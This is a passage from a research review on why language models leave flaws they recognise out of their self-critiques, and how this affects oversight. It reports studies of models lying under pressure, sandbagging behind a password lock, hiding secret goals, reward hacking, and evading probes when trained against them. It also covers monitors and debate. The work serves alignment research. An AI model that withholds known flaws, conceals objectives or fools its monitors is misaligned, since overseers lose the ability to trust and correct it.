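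### When the question gives the flaw away

The main weakness of the test is that a direct question may lead the model to recognise a flaw it had not recognised when it wrote the critique. Decoys control for a habit of saying yes, but they don't rule this out, because a model that first finds the flaws after reading the questions will also affirm real flaws and reject decoys. Such flaws still count towards the critique gap as measured by direct questions, but it would be misleading to say that the model had noticed them and left them out.

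One way to limit the problem is to begin with questions that reveal less.

| Question about the exam-score program | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| Is anything wrong with this program? | Nothing specific |
| Is anything wrong with the line that calculates the average? | Where to look |
| Does that line give the right average for an ordinary list of scores? | Where to look and what to check |
| Does that line divide by the wrong number? | The flaw itself |

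The first three questions should require the model to name the flaw, since a bare "yes" would not locate it. Each question also needs its own decoys. If the model names the divisor when pointed only to the line, the question hasn't told it what is wrong. If it confirms the bug only when asked the last question, it more likely worked out the flaw while answering. Researchers should report recognition at every level, not just the one that gives the largest gap.

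Testers can also limit the model to a one-word answer, which leaves less room for fresh reasoning. This limit may miss flaws that the model can recognise only by working through an example, so it makes sense to report results with and without reasoning. When the model is allowed to reason before answering direct questions, it should also be allowed to reason before writing its critiques.

Another control is to ask the questions without showing the program. If the model can still tell real flaws from decoys, it is relying on the wording of the questions or on which mistakes are common. Using corrected versions of the program prevents this in the main test, but these cues could still affect how the model judges false complaints about the original program.

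An internal score can help because the researchers can record it before they ask the model anything. They would use a probe that has passed the usual controls for difficulty and wording to compare the hidden states at the faulty line with those at the same line in a corrected version. The probe must not be trained on the flaws it is tested on, a condition that Gekhman and colleagues set for their measure of hidden knowledge. A high score before the direct question would be evidence that the question didn't create the signal. A low score would be weaker evidence, since Cywiński's models often held a secret that didn't show up in the hidden states examined. In either case, the researchers should keep the score separate from the count of 306, which is based on what the model says when asked.

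Researchers could measure the size of the problem by planting knowledge in a model. They might invent a programming library and teach one copy of the model that a certain function reorders the list it receives, while giving a second copy the same amount of training on unrelated facts. Both copies would then answer direct questions about programs in which the reordering causes a bug. If the untaught copy affirmed 25% of the real flaws and 15% of the decoys, its apparent recognition would be (0.25 − 0.15) / 0.85, or about 12%. Since it had never learned the rule, the researchers would know that some of the answer came from the question or the program. They could also run the missing experiment on knowledge of a particular flaw by having the taught copy write and criticise its own programs.

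### When the test finds no gap

Suppose the critiques had mentioned 300 flaws instead of 220. The estimated gap would be 6 flaws, with an approximate 95% interval from zero to 16. That interval would cover only flaws the model affirms under these direct questions but leaves out of these critiques, so the model might still recognise any number of the other 94 flaws on a different test.

This limit is hard to remove because, as Greenblatt and colleagues explain, one reasonable prompt can show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks the capability would mean ruling out every such prompt. If Casademunt and colleagues had stopped after ten ordinary responses to each question, they would have seen 26% of the facts and might have concluded that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a censored model, knew little else. Fine-tuning revealed far more, but they still could not tell whether the remaining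 facts were hidden or unknown.

A null result can also come from a weak test. Decoys that are more tempting than the real flaws make recognition look too low, and a lenient judge makes the critiques look too complete. Researchers can check whether the procedure detects a known gap by running it on a model with planted knowledge. Finding no gap in an ordinary model means very little unless the procedure passes this check. If it passes, the researchers could reasonably conclude that any remaining gap is small for that model, those kinds of flaw and the methods they tried.

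## Why recognised flaws go unmentioned, and what draws them out

Counting the flaws that a model recognises but doesn't mention leaves open why it left them out. If the teacher's model confirms the wrong divisor when asked about it but omits it from its critique of the exam-score program, there are at least five possible causes:

- The teacher collected too few critiques, and the bug would have turned up in another one.
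- The model can tell that the line is faulty but can't put the fault into words.
- The model's hidden states contain the information, but its statements about its own work draw on those states only weakly.
- Training rewarded critiques that people liked or already agreed with, and this complaint wasn't one of them.
- The model withheld the complaint because of what reporting it would lead to.

Several of these can apply to the same flaw, but each calls for a different remedy.

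### Better reports or just more complaints

A remedy can increase the number of real flaws a model mentions by getting it to report more of those it recognises, helping it recognise more, or making it complain more. In an invented example, a set of answers contains 100 real flaws, and three kinds of training each raise the number mentioned from 40 to 60.

| Critic | Complaints | Real flaws found | Share of flaws found | Share of complaints that are valid | Flaws recognised on a direct test |
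|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 40% | 80% | 70 |
| Reports more | 75 | 60 | 60% | 80% | 70 |
| Recognises more | 75 | 60 | 60% | 80% | 90 |
| Complains more | 300 | 60 | 60% | 20% | 70 |

All three trained critics find the same share of flaws. Anyone using the critic that complains more would also have to rule out 240 false complaints. These affect the share of valid complaints, but not the share of flaws found or the size of the critique gap. If each critic recognises every real flaw it mentions, the gap falls from 30 flaws to 10 for both the critic that reports more and the one that complains more. It stays at 30 for the critic that recognises more, even though that critic has also improved.

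The share of complaints that are valid also depends on how many answers are wrong. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a password-locked version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that hid its skill at mathematics. Without giving the password, they had the model continue the conversation past its solution, starting with the user's next message. The model admitted an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its correct ones. At these rates, about 66% of the admissions are valid if half the solutions are wrong, but only about 18% if one in ten is wrong.

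### Too few critiques

A model may mention the divisor bug in only some of its critiques. If each critique has a probability p of mentioning it, independently of the others, then:

chance that at least one of n critiques mentions the bug = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each critique has a 10% chance of mentioning the bug, 16 critiques have an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to 15%. If the bug turns up in some further critiques written in response to exactly the same request, the teacher had probably collected too few. If it is still missing after several hundred, there is probably another cause.

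The obvious remedy is to collect more critiques, which narrowed the gap when Saunders and colleagues showed labellers eight instead of one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used a more selective search with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find problems in ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a passage it quotes from the answer. The search makes it begin with a quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the best two, and extends each of those in the same way. Four rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques, from which the search picks the one with the highest score:

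score = predicted human rating + m × number of quoted passages

A larger m favours longer critiques, which included more of the real problems but also more nitpicks and invented bugs. The search doesn't change the model, so it can't improve the model's ability to recognise flaws. It brings out more of the complaints the model could already write, both true and false, and uses the predicted rating to remove some of the false ones.

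### Detecting a flaw without being able to describe it

If the model reliably tells the faulty line from a corrected one but can't explain the fault in any number of attempts, it may lack the words to describe it. In that case, more samples won't help. Further evidence of this cause would be that the model picks the right explanation when the teacher offers several plausible ones.

Experiments with concept injection suggest that detection and description can occur separately. Researchers find the pattern in a model's hidden states that goes with a concept, such as "bread", and add it to the hidden states while the model is doing something else. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how open models do this. In Gemma 3 27B, detection depended on components about 70% of the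 way through the layers, while naming the concept relied on largely different components in later layers.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also injected random patterns with no known meaning. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed these less often than real concepts, in 9 of 100 trials even at high strength, and the words it claimed to detect had no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up the words, though it may have been right that something was there. Similarly, a critic could be right to object to the divisor line but give a false explanation.

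One remedy is to ask the model for something easier to produce than an explanation, such as a list of scores for which the program gives the wrong average. If the model gave 60, 80 and 100, the teacher could run the program on them and confirm the error. A checklist of common mistakes could also give the model the words to describe the flaw, but it might lead the model to report mistakes that aren't there.

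### Limited access to hidden states

The sign of this cause is that when researchers change an internal signal, the model's behaviour changes but its self-reports stay the same. This is half of the double dissociation that Agolli describes.

In his main experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, then injected one of 50 concepts. To succeed, the model had to name the concept correctly and report an injected thought before writing the word for it, since otherwise it could have worked out the concept from its own text. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain its successes.

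Some of the failures resemble the critique gap. When Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and then that the ocean was calm, so the concept had affected its writing but not its report of what it detected.

Part of the problem may be a learned habit of denial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that when a direction associated with refusing requests was removed from Gemma's hidden states, detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims of detection rose from 0% to 7.3%. Correcting for guesses, as in the worked example with decoys, lowers the 63.8% only to about 61%. Removing the direction gave the model no information about the concepts, so it probably improved reporting rather than recognition. However, the model both detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

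In a second intervention, which worked better, the researchers trained a single vector of numbers and added it to the model. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training, without increasing false claims.

Training models to converse seems to create both the ability to detect injections and the habit of denying them. Before this training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. The researchers also tested versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at successive stages of training. It could tell the two kinds of trial apart only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Training on good examples alone didn't produce this ability.

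These results may have little bearing on ordinary critiques. Lindsey warns that concept injection puts models in an unnatural situation. A critic can also find the divisor bug by rereading the program, without access to its earlier hidden states. Limited access to those states better explains why a critic omits flaws that the text doesn't show, such as presenting a guessed date as fact. To check whether finding a flaw requires this access, researchers could give the same answer to another model of similar ability. If that model finds the flaw from the text alone, access to the original hidden states wasn't necessary.

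### Training on what people approve of

Developers often train models to produce responses that people rate highly. This can discourage true complaints that raters have trouble verifying. Suppose a model gains one point for each complaint a rater accepts and loses one for each complaint a rater rejects. If raters accept a correct complaint about an obscure flaw only 30% of the time, reporting the flaw scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. Leaving it out scores zero, so the model learns not to mention such flaws even if it recognises them.

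Raters may also prefer critiques that match their own opinion. Researchers could test for this by keeping the exam-score program the same and varying what the user says about it. If the model stops mentioning the divisor bug when the user says the program looks fine, it is probably adapting its critique to the user's opinion. Researchers could also compare the model's critiques before and after training on ratings, and check whether the flaws it stops mentioning are mostly ones that raters find hard to verify.

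### The reporter problem

Careful raters would reduce these effects, but they can reward only what they can judge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this difficulty with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond.

One part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a plan to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose results look good. But someone might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still looks good. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the false image accurately, but the people see only a diamond.

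Suppose developers add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They can't reliably label the cases that fool people, so they train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. They hope it will become a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor represents into human terms. But it could become a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still there?"

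| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the camera image | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training set contains only cases like the first two rows, both reporters get a perfect score, so training doesn't favour the honest one. If it also includes cases like the last row, labelled with the person's wrong answer, training favours the human simulator.

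Christiano and colleagues make the argument precise by assuming that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has a variable for what occupies each point in space. A direct translator calculates the person's variable from the predictor's. A human simulator runs the person's network on the footage. Real models are messier, so the argument shows that the training method can fail but not how often.

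Simple fixes can have loopholes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for instance in response to changes in the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could vary its answers more without being any more honest, by using the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

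A critic trained on human ratings has the same problem. If raters never notice a certain kind of bug, their ratings don't reward a critic for reporting it. Researchers can test for this using flaws that raters miss but that can be confirmed by running the code or asking an expert. If the model recognises these flaws when asked directly, but its critiques mention mainly flaws that raters notice, it has probably learned to write what a rater would conclude.

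### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues partly avoided the reporter problem by planting bugs, so that raters knew about a serious flaw without having to find it. The training had three main steps:

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and described each one. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
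2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code, including one based on their own description. They rated whether each critique mentioned the bug, whether it invented problems, and how helpful it was overall.
3. The researchers trained a second model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

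CriticGPT's critiques of ChatGPT are close to self-critique because CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in the study started from the same partly trained model. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on code with natural errors.

McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. On natural errors, CriticGPT without the search was more cautious than ChatGPT. A larger share of its complaints were valid, but its critiques could be less complete. However, that version of ChatGPT had received far more training. CriticGPT did better on both measures than a version of ChatGPT trained by a similar amount, so its training had done more than increase the number of complaints.

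These ratings cover only what the critiques contain, so they can't show whether CriticGPT reported more of the bugs it already recognised or learned to recognise new ones. Both seem possible. The earlier critic may have caught some of the contractors' bugs in one attempt and missed them in another, but thousands of examples of good criticism could also teach a model what bugs look like.

CriticGPT also objected to many answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When contractors reviewed these answers with the critiques, they decided in 24% of cases that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first contractor had called flawless. The comparison is uneven, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had objected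 to, and a persuasive critique may sway a rater.

Models still reported nonexistent problems much more often than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer that didn't exist.

### Rewarding the confession separately

If admitting a flaw lowers the reward for an answer, training discourages the model from admitting it. OpenAI's confessions method, which Joglekar and colleagues introduced in December 2025, removes this penalty. After answering, the model writes a separate confession about what it did wrong. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and does not change the answer's reward.

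Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this design by comparing it to an "anonymous tip line" that lets the model turn itself in without giving up what it gained (reprinted in Willison, 2026). Suppose a faulty answer earns one point because the grader overlooks the fault. If admitting the fault cancels that point, the model ends with nothing, so it scores higher by staying silent. If an honest confession instead earns a point of its own, the model ends with two points by confessing and only one by staying silent.

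According to a summary in *Split Personality Training*, the trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. This suggests that confessions can produce true reports, although the result is convincing only if false confessions are also rare.

The separate reward targets omissions caused by a preference for approval or by withholding, so it doesn't directly help a model that can't recognise a flaw. A person or another model also has to judge whether each confession is honest. If the judge doesn't know about a flaw, a confession that omits it can still receive the full reward, which brings back the reporter problem.

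Another approach would be to reward a model when its answer agrees with its assessment of that answer. Agolli points out that a model could earn this reward by learning to approve whatever it writes. Training for agreement could therefore remove the only sign of a flaw. Agolli suggests treating a negative self-assessment as a reason to check the answer, without automatically withdrawing it.

### Deliberate withholding

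A model deliberately withholds a flaw if it recognises the flaw, could describe it, and omits it because of the consequences of reporting it. Whether the model has anything like a human intention is a separate question. The main sign of deliberate withholding is that the model reports the flaw when doing so doesn't conflict with its instructions or goals, but omits it when there is a conflict.

*The MASK Benchmark* found that most leading models scored well on tests of truthfulness but often lied when pressured to lie. However, a denial alone is weak evidence that a model is withholding something, because many of the models that Cooney and colleagues reviewed may not have held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

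Wang and colleagues compared remedies on five groups of questions that Claude models often answered dishonestly. They counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. In one group, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user implied a harmful purpose, but right ones when the user didn't. In another, the researchers questioned a model that others had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it.

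The most effective training used examples in which the prompt encouraged deception and the model responded honestly. It raised the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and adding an instruction to be honest raised it to 65%. Training on code, general instructions or web text had clearly smaller effects, so disrupting a habit of lying can't fully explain the improvement. Since the honesty examples didn't contain the facts the models were concealing, the training must mainly have made the models report more of what they already knew.

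The model with the hidden goal improved least. Honesty training alone brought it to 36%, compared with 10% for prompting. But with an honesty prompt and four attempts, its chance of giving at least one honest response was about as high as with a single attempt after the best intervention. So a model may have withheld a flaw even if it mentions it in a later critique, because repeated sampling can also bring out something a model has learned to conceal.

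Even before honesty training, the models were fairly good at recognising their own false statements, with an average AUROC of 0.82, and the best method raised this only to 0.88. Quoting the conversation back to the model worked better than asking a follow-up question within it. The teacher could easily do the same by pasting the program into a new session. Most versions of the detector flagged about 5% of responses to ordinary requests, and some of those responses did contain errors.

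Later work suggests that improving recognition is hard. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, these detectors barely outperformed models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often did better.

### Training models to admit what they hid

It seems easier to teach a model to admit things. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave the model longer tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline.

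They measured the results with an F1 score, which combines the share of admissions that are valid (P) with the share of secret objectives that the model admits (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is high only if both shares are high, so a model can't do well just by confessing to everything. The original model always denied having a secret objective and scored 0. The trained model averaged 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. The objective was in the model's instructions throughout, so the training made the model more often truthfully report something it already had access to.

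The trained model was less reliable at describing the objective than at admitting that it had one. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. It did best when Li and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question before open ones, and starting with an open question led to more denials. It also reported what it had been instructed to do whether or not it had succeeded, so these admissions show less about its ability to criticise its own output.

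*Split Personality Training* comes closer to self-critique because the model reviews its own responses. As a control, it compares the honest persona with an ordinary version of the same Llama model that had never learned about the fictional reward hacks.

| Reviewer | Responses with a hack flagged | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the hidden knowledge, before persona training | 0% | 100% |
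| Ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model flagged 46.1% of the hacks, which shows how many a reviewer can flag from the text alone. The persona's training examples contained none of the fictional hacks, so it probably flagged most of the rest using what the model had learned earlier. When half the responses contain a hack, about 95% of the persona's flags are valid. These figures are good evidence that the training increased true reports, not just complaints.

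Wang and colleagues tried a similar honest persona and found no clear advantage over ordinary honesty training. They used different models and measured general honesty as well as the detection of false statements, which may partly explain the different result. The instructions in *Split Personality Training* also made the persona's task easier by specifying what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

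In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the model something to hide or a reason to hide it. The results show that training can get a model to reveal concealed information, but they are weak evidence that ordinary models deliberately leave natural errors out of their critiques. If the teacher's model omits the divisor bug, it makes sense to ask for several more critiques in fresh sessions before suspecting concealment.

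## Using self-critique in oversight when the gap remains

More samples, better prompts and better training can narrow the critique gap, but nobody has shown how to close it. Anyone who uses self-critiques for oversight therefore has to plan for a critic that leaves out some of the flaws it recognises. Such a critic can still help a reviewer who keeps looking for flaws independently, but it becomes dangerous when people assume that anything it doesn't criticise is sound.

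### What reviewers found with a critic's help

The best early evidence that a critic helps even when it doesn't report every flaw comes from an experiment by Saunders and colleagues. They asked labellers to write every criticism they could think of for summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by the model's own helpfulness score, and could adopt any of them with a click.

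Each question had three summaries: one by the model, an honest one by a labeller, and one by the same labeller with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot. With the model's critiques, labellers found about 50% more flaws across the three kinds of summary and took about as long as they did without them.

| Measure | Working alone | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
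| Average rating of the model's summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The last three rows cover the misleading summaries, whose writers knew the deliberate flaw and judged the criticisms. These rows are the most convincing part of the experiment. If labellers had simply accepted whatever the model suggested, the share of valid criticisms would have fallen, but it hardly changed.

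However, those rows don't measure self-critique, since people wrote the misleading summaries. The first two rows do, but in those cases nobody knew the flaws in advance, so some of the added criticisms may have been wrong. Many of the criticisms were also minor. Even with help, labellers missed 55% of the deliberate flaws.

The experiment also hints at how people might come to rely too much on a critic. Assisted labellers adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unassisted labellers wrote in total. If assisted labellers found 50% more flaws overall, they must have written only about half as many critiques themselves as the unassisted group did. The model may already have made the points they would have made. They may also have searched less carefully, which would be a problem if the critic tended to miss the same kinds of flaw.

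### What a critic's silence is worth

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are flawed, and its critic objects to 70% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 are flawed, and the critic passes 60 of these. It also passes 720 of the 800 sound ones. The chance that an output has a flaw when the critic is silent is therefore:

60 / (60 + 720) = 7.7%

So silence is useful here, because it lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 7.7%.

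A developer might then train the model to produce outputs that the critic doesn't object to. In the worse case, unreported flaws replace many of the reported ones. The flaw rate stays at 20%, but the critic now objects to only 30% of flawed outputs. In the better case, the model stops producing most of the reported flaws, and its unreported flaws stay as they were. The critic again objects to only 30% of flawed outputs, but far fewer outputs are flawed.

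| Of 1,000 outputs | Before training | Reported flaws replaced | Reported flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 200 | 200 | 86 |
| Flawed, critic objects | 140 | 60 | 26 |
| Flawed, critic silent | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| Sound, critic silent | 720 | 720 | 823 |
| Chance of a flaw when the critic is silent | 7.7% | 16.3% | 6.8% |

In the worse case, silence lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 16.3%, so the developer learns very little from it. The critic objects to 30% of flawed outputs in both cases, so the developer can't use that rate to tell them apart. The total number of objections doesn't distinguish them either, because it falls from 220 to 140 in the worse case and to about 117 in the better one, and both drops could look like progress.

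A random audit would help. If experts thoroughly checked 300 outputs that the critic had passed, they would expect to find about 23 flawed ones if the true rate were 7.7% and about 49 if it were 16.3%. The margin of error would be three or four percentage points, so the audit would usually distinguish the two rates. The developer would have to repeat the audit after further training, and it would work only if the experts could find flaws that the critic had left out.

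These figures count whole outputs, so a critic that reported only the crash in the exam-score program would get full credit. A teacher who then fixed the crash would still get the wrong averages.

### The argument that training produces misleading outputs

Saunders and colleagues give an argument for expecting the worse case, under a warning that it is "highly speculative". It concerns tasks that people can't judge without help, and runs roughly as follows:

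1. People can't tell good answers from bad ones by themselves, but they can if someone points out the flaws.
2. Developers train the model to give answers in which people, helped by a critic, find nothing wrong.
3. The model can produce some good answers, but its critic can't always explain why a worse answer is worse.
4. People therefore accept some of the worse answers, and training does nothing to discourage them.
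5. With enough training, the model produces answers that look good to people but aren't.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that developers should improve the critic until it is at least as good as the generator.

The assumption that people depend entirely on the critic is often too strong. A teacher can run the exam-score program on a few lists, and an expert can check a sample of answers in full. Both checks provide a training signal that doesn't depend on the critic. The assumption is more realistic for long research reports or large programs, where an independent check might take weeks.

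Whether models generate better than they critique is also debatable. In the 2022 experiments, selecting answers by critique usually gave better results than taking an answer at random. But this result is an average over ordinary answers, whereas training searches for answers that get a high reward. Training could therefore find a kind of flaw that the critic misses, even if the critic does well on average.

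Even if training doesn't discourage bad answers, the model may not produce them. The argument that it will depends on misleading answers having some advantage, even a slight one. In an invented example, an answer earns a point if people accept no complaint about it. Sound answers earn the point 90% of the time, because people sometimes accept a false complaint. Answers with a flaw that the critic reports earn it 30% of the time, and those with a flaw that the critic never mentions earn it 90% of the time. Training will then remove the reported flaws but won't favour sound answers over those with unmentioned flaws. If the answers with unmentioned flaws are also simpler and smoother, and earn the point 95% of the time, training will favour them. Such an advantage seems plausible, since a careful answer with many qualifications gives a critic more to object to.

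Developers could also keep retraining the critic on the model's latest answers. This should help with new flaws that someone notices and labels, but not with flaws that nobody notices, so the reporter problem would remain.

Saunders and colleagues provide a little direct evidence. They had their critic choose among two, four or eight answers, with people judging the critiques, to estimate what training against the critic might do without actually doing the training. Choosing among four worked better than choosing among two, but choosing among eight may have been worse than four. We would expect this if having more answers to choose from made it easier to find ones that fooled the process. The results were noisy, though.

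### Letting critiques decide between answers

Debate is one proposal for using critiques on hard tasks. In a simple two-step version, a model answers a question, a critic critiques the answer, and a person accepts the answer only if the critique fails. The person has to judge only the critique, which may be much easier than judging the answer.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether this could work on the pairs of honest and misleading summaries from their assistance experiment, using the model's helpfulness score in place of the person's judgement. The model wrote several critiques of each summary, and the researchers kept the highest helpfulness score. They then measured how often the honest summary scored lower than the misleading one, and compared this with the result from using the flaw score, the model's direct yes-or-no judgement of the summary.

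Writing more critiques made the choice more accurate, but never as accurate as the flaw score. Its accuracy seemed to be levelling off below the score's, so more critiques would probably not have closed the gap. For this task, a developer would have done better to train on people's direct judgements than on debate.

This result may not hold for debate in general. The model had not been trained to debate, and the helpfulness score didn't measure severity, so a correct complaint about a small point could score higher than a less certain complaint about the deliberate flaw. The errors in the human judgements behind the flaw score were probably mostly careless ones, which tend to cancel out over many examples. Debate should have a bigger advantage where people consistently err in the same direction, because adding more examples doesn't correct those errors.

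The result suggests that when a model's judgements are better than its critiques, as on these summaries, the developer should look more closely at outputs that have a high flaw score but no convincing critique. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the critic passes 60 flawed outputs and 720 sound ones. Suppose the flaw score flags 60% of those flawed outputs and 10% of the sound ones. Reviewers then have 108 more outputs to check, of which 36 are flawed, and the share of flawed outputs among those passed falls from 7.7% to 3.6%. The method works to the extent that the model recognises flaws it doesn't report.

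### Whether a second critic helps

The value of adding a second critic depends on how often it catches flaws that the first one misses. Suppose both critics object to 70% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones overall. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a flaw when neither objects is 2.7%, compared with 7.7% when a single critic doesn't object. If the second critic catches only 20% of the flawed outputs that the first one passed, the chance is 6.9%. If it catches only 10% of them, the chance stays at 7.7%, because it objects to sound outputs at the same rate.

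Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how far models share mistakes. They started from an existing measure called error consistency. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong (c_obs) with how often this would happen by chance given their accuracies (c_exp):

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, k is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. When one model is wrong, the other is then also wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it gave each option.

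They then had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. This was partly because accurate models resemble each other, but a weaker link remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

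Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The models are all old now, and the study measured similarity with multiple-choice questions. It also can't show that similarity caused the generous marks.

Later studies generally support the finding that models share mistakes:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The figure for pairs of human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.
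- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and their errors had correlations of roughly 0.64 to 0.67 after the researchers limited the effect of extreme cases.

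The benefit of choosing a critic from another developer is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more mistakes if they have the same developer or underlying design, but the study of small models found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. An outside critic is probably the better choice, but a developer should measure what it catches rather than assume its mistakes are independent.

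There is some room for optimism about critiques, because these studies measure only how models answer questions. For 98.4% of the questions in the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote discards a right answer that only one model gives, but a reviewer who can check objections can keep a good one that only one critic raises. Some of those right answers were surely guesses, and a reviewer would have to work through many bad objections. Still, pooling the critics' objections is better than asking whether most critics approve.

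Shared mistakes are also different from favouritism. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model rated transcripts less than 0.2 points higher out of 10 when told that Claude had written them. It therefore showed almost no bias towards work labelled as Claude's, but it could still miss the same flaws when judging its own work as it did when writing it.

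### Training against a probe

A developer could avoid critiques altogether and supervise a model with a probe, which costs little to run. But if the developer trains the model to lower the probe's score, the score can fall for two reasons:

change in average score = effect of writing different text + effect of representing the same text differently

Only the first is an improvement in behaviour. The second lets the model carry on as before while the probe stops working.

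Libon and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where they trained two models against probes for harmful content. With a fixed probe, the training penalty fell to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much rarer. The same method raised Qwen3-14B's honesty on the MASK benchmark from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes could still detect dishonesty after this training, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99.

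Those results came from new probes fitted to the trained model, so they don't show that developers can train against a probe without spoiling it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on harmful content and also tested the original probe. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 training updates, whether or not the researchers updated the probe used for training. New probes reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC for one model was 0.30, so it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

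The damage came mainly from letting training adjust the hidden states directly to lower the score. When Fel and colleagues used the score only as a reward for each finished text, the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. They ran each of these settings only once, but found the same pattern over three runs on a different task, in which a model had to solve number puzzles without opening a file that contained the target.

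| Training on the number puzzles | Opens the forbidden file | Original probe's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nearly always | Not reported here |
| Probe score as a reward only | Almost never | 0.87–0.90 |
| Training also adjusts hidden states to lower the score | Almost never | 0.57 |

Before training, the probe's accuracy was 0.98. A new probe fitted after training reached 0.97–0.98 with either method, so the information was still in the hidden states.

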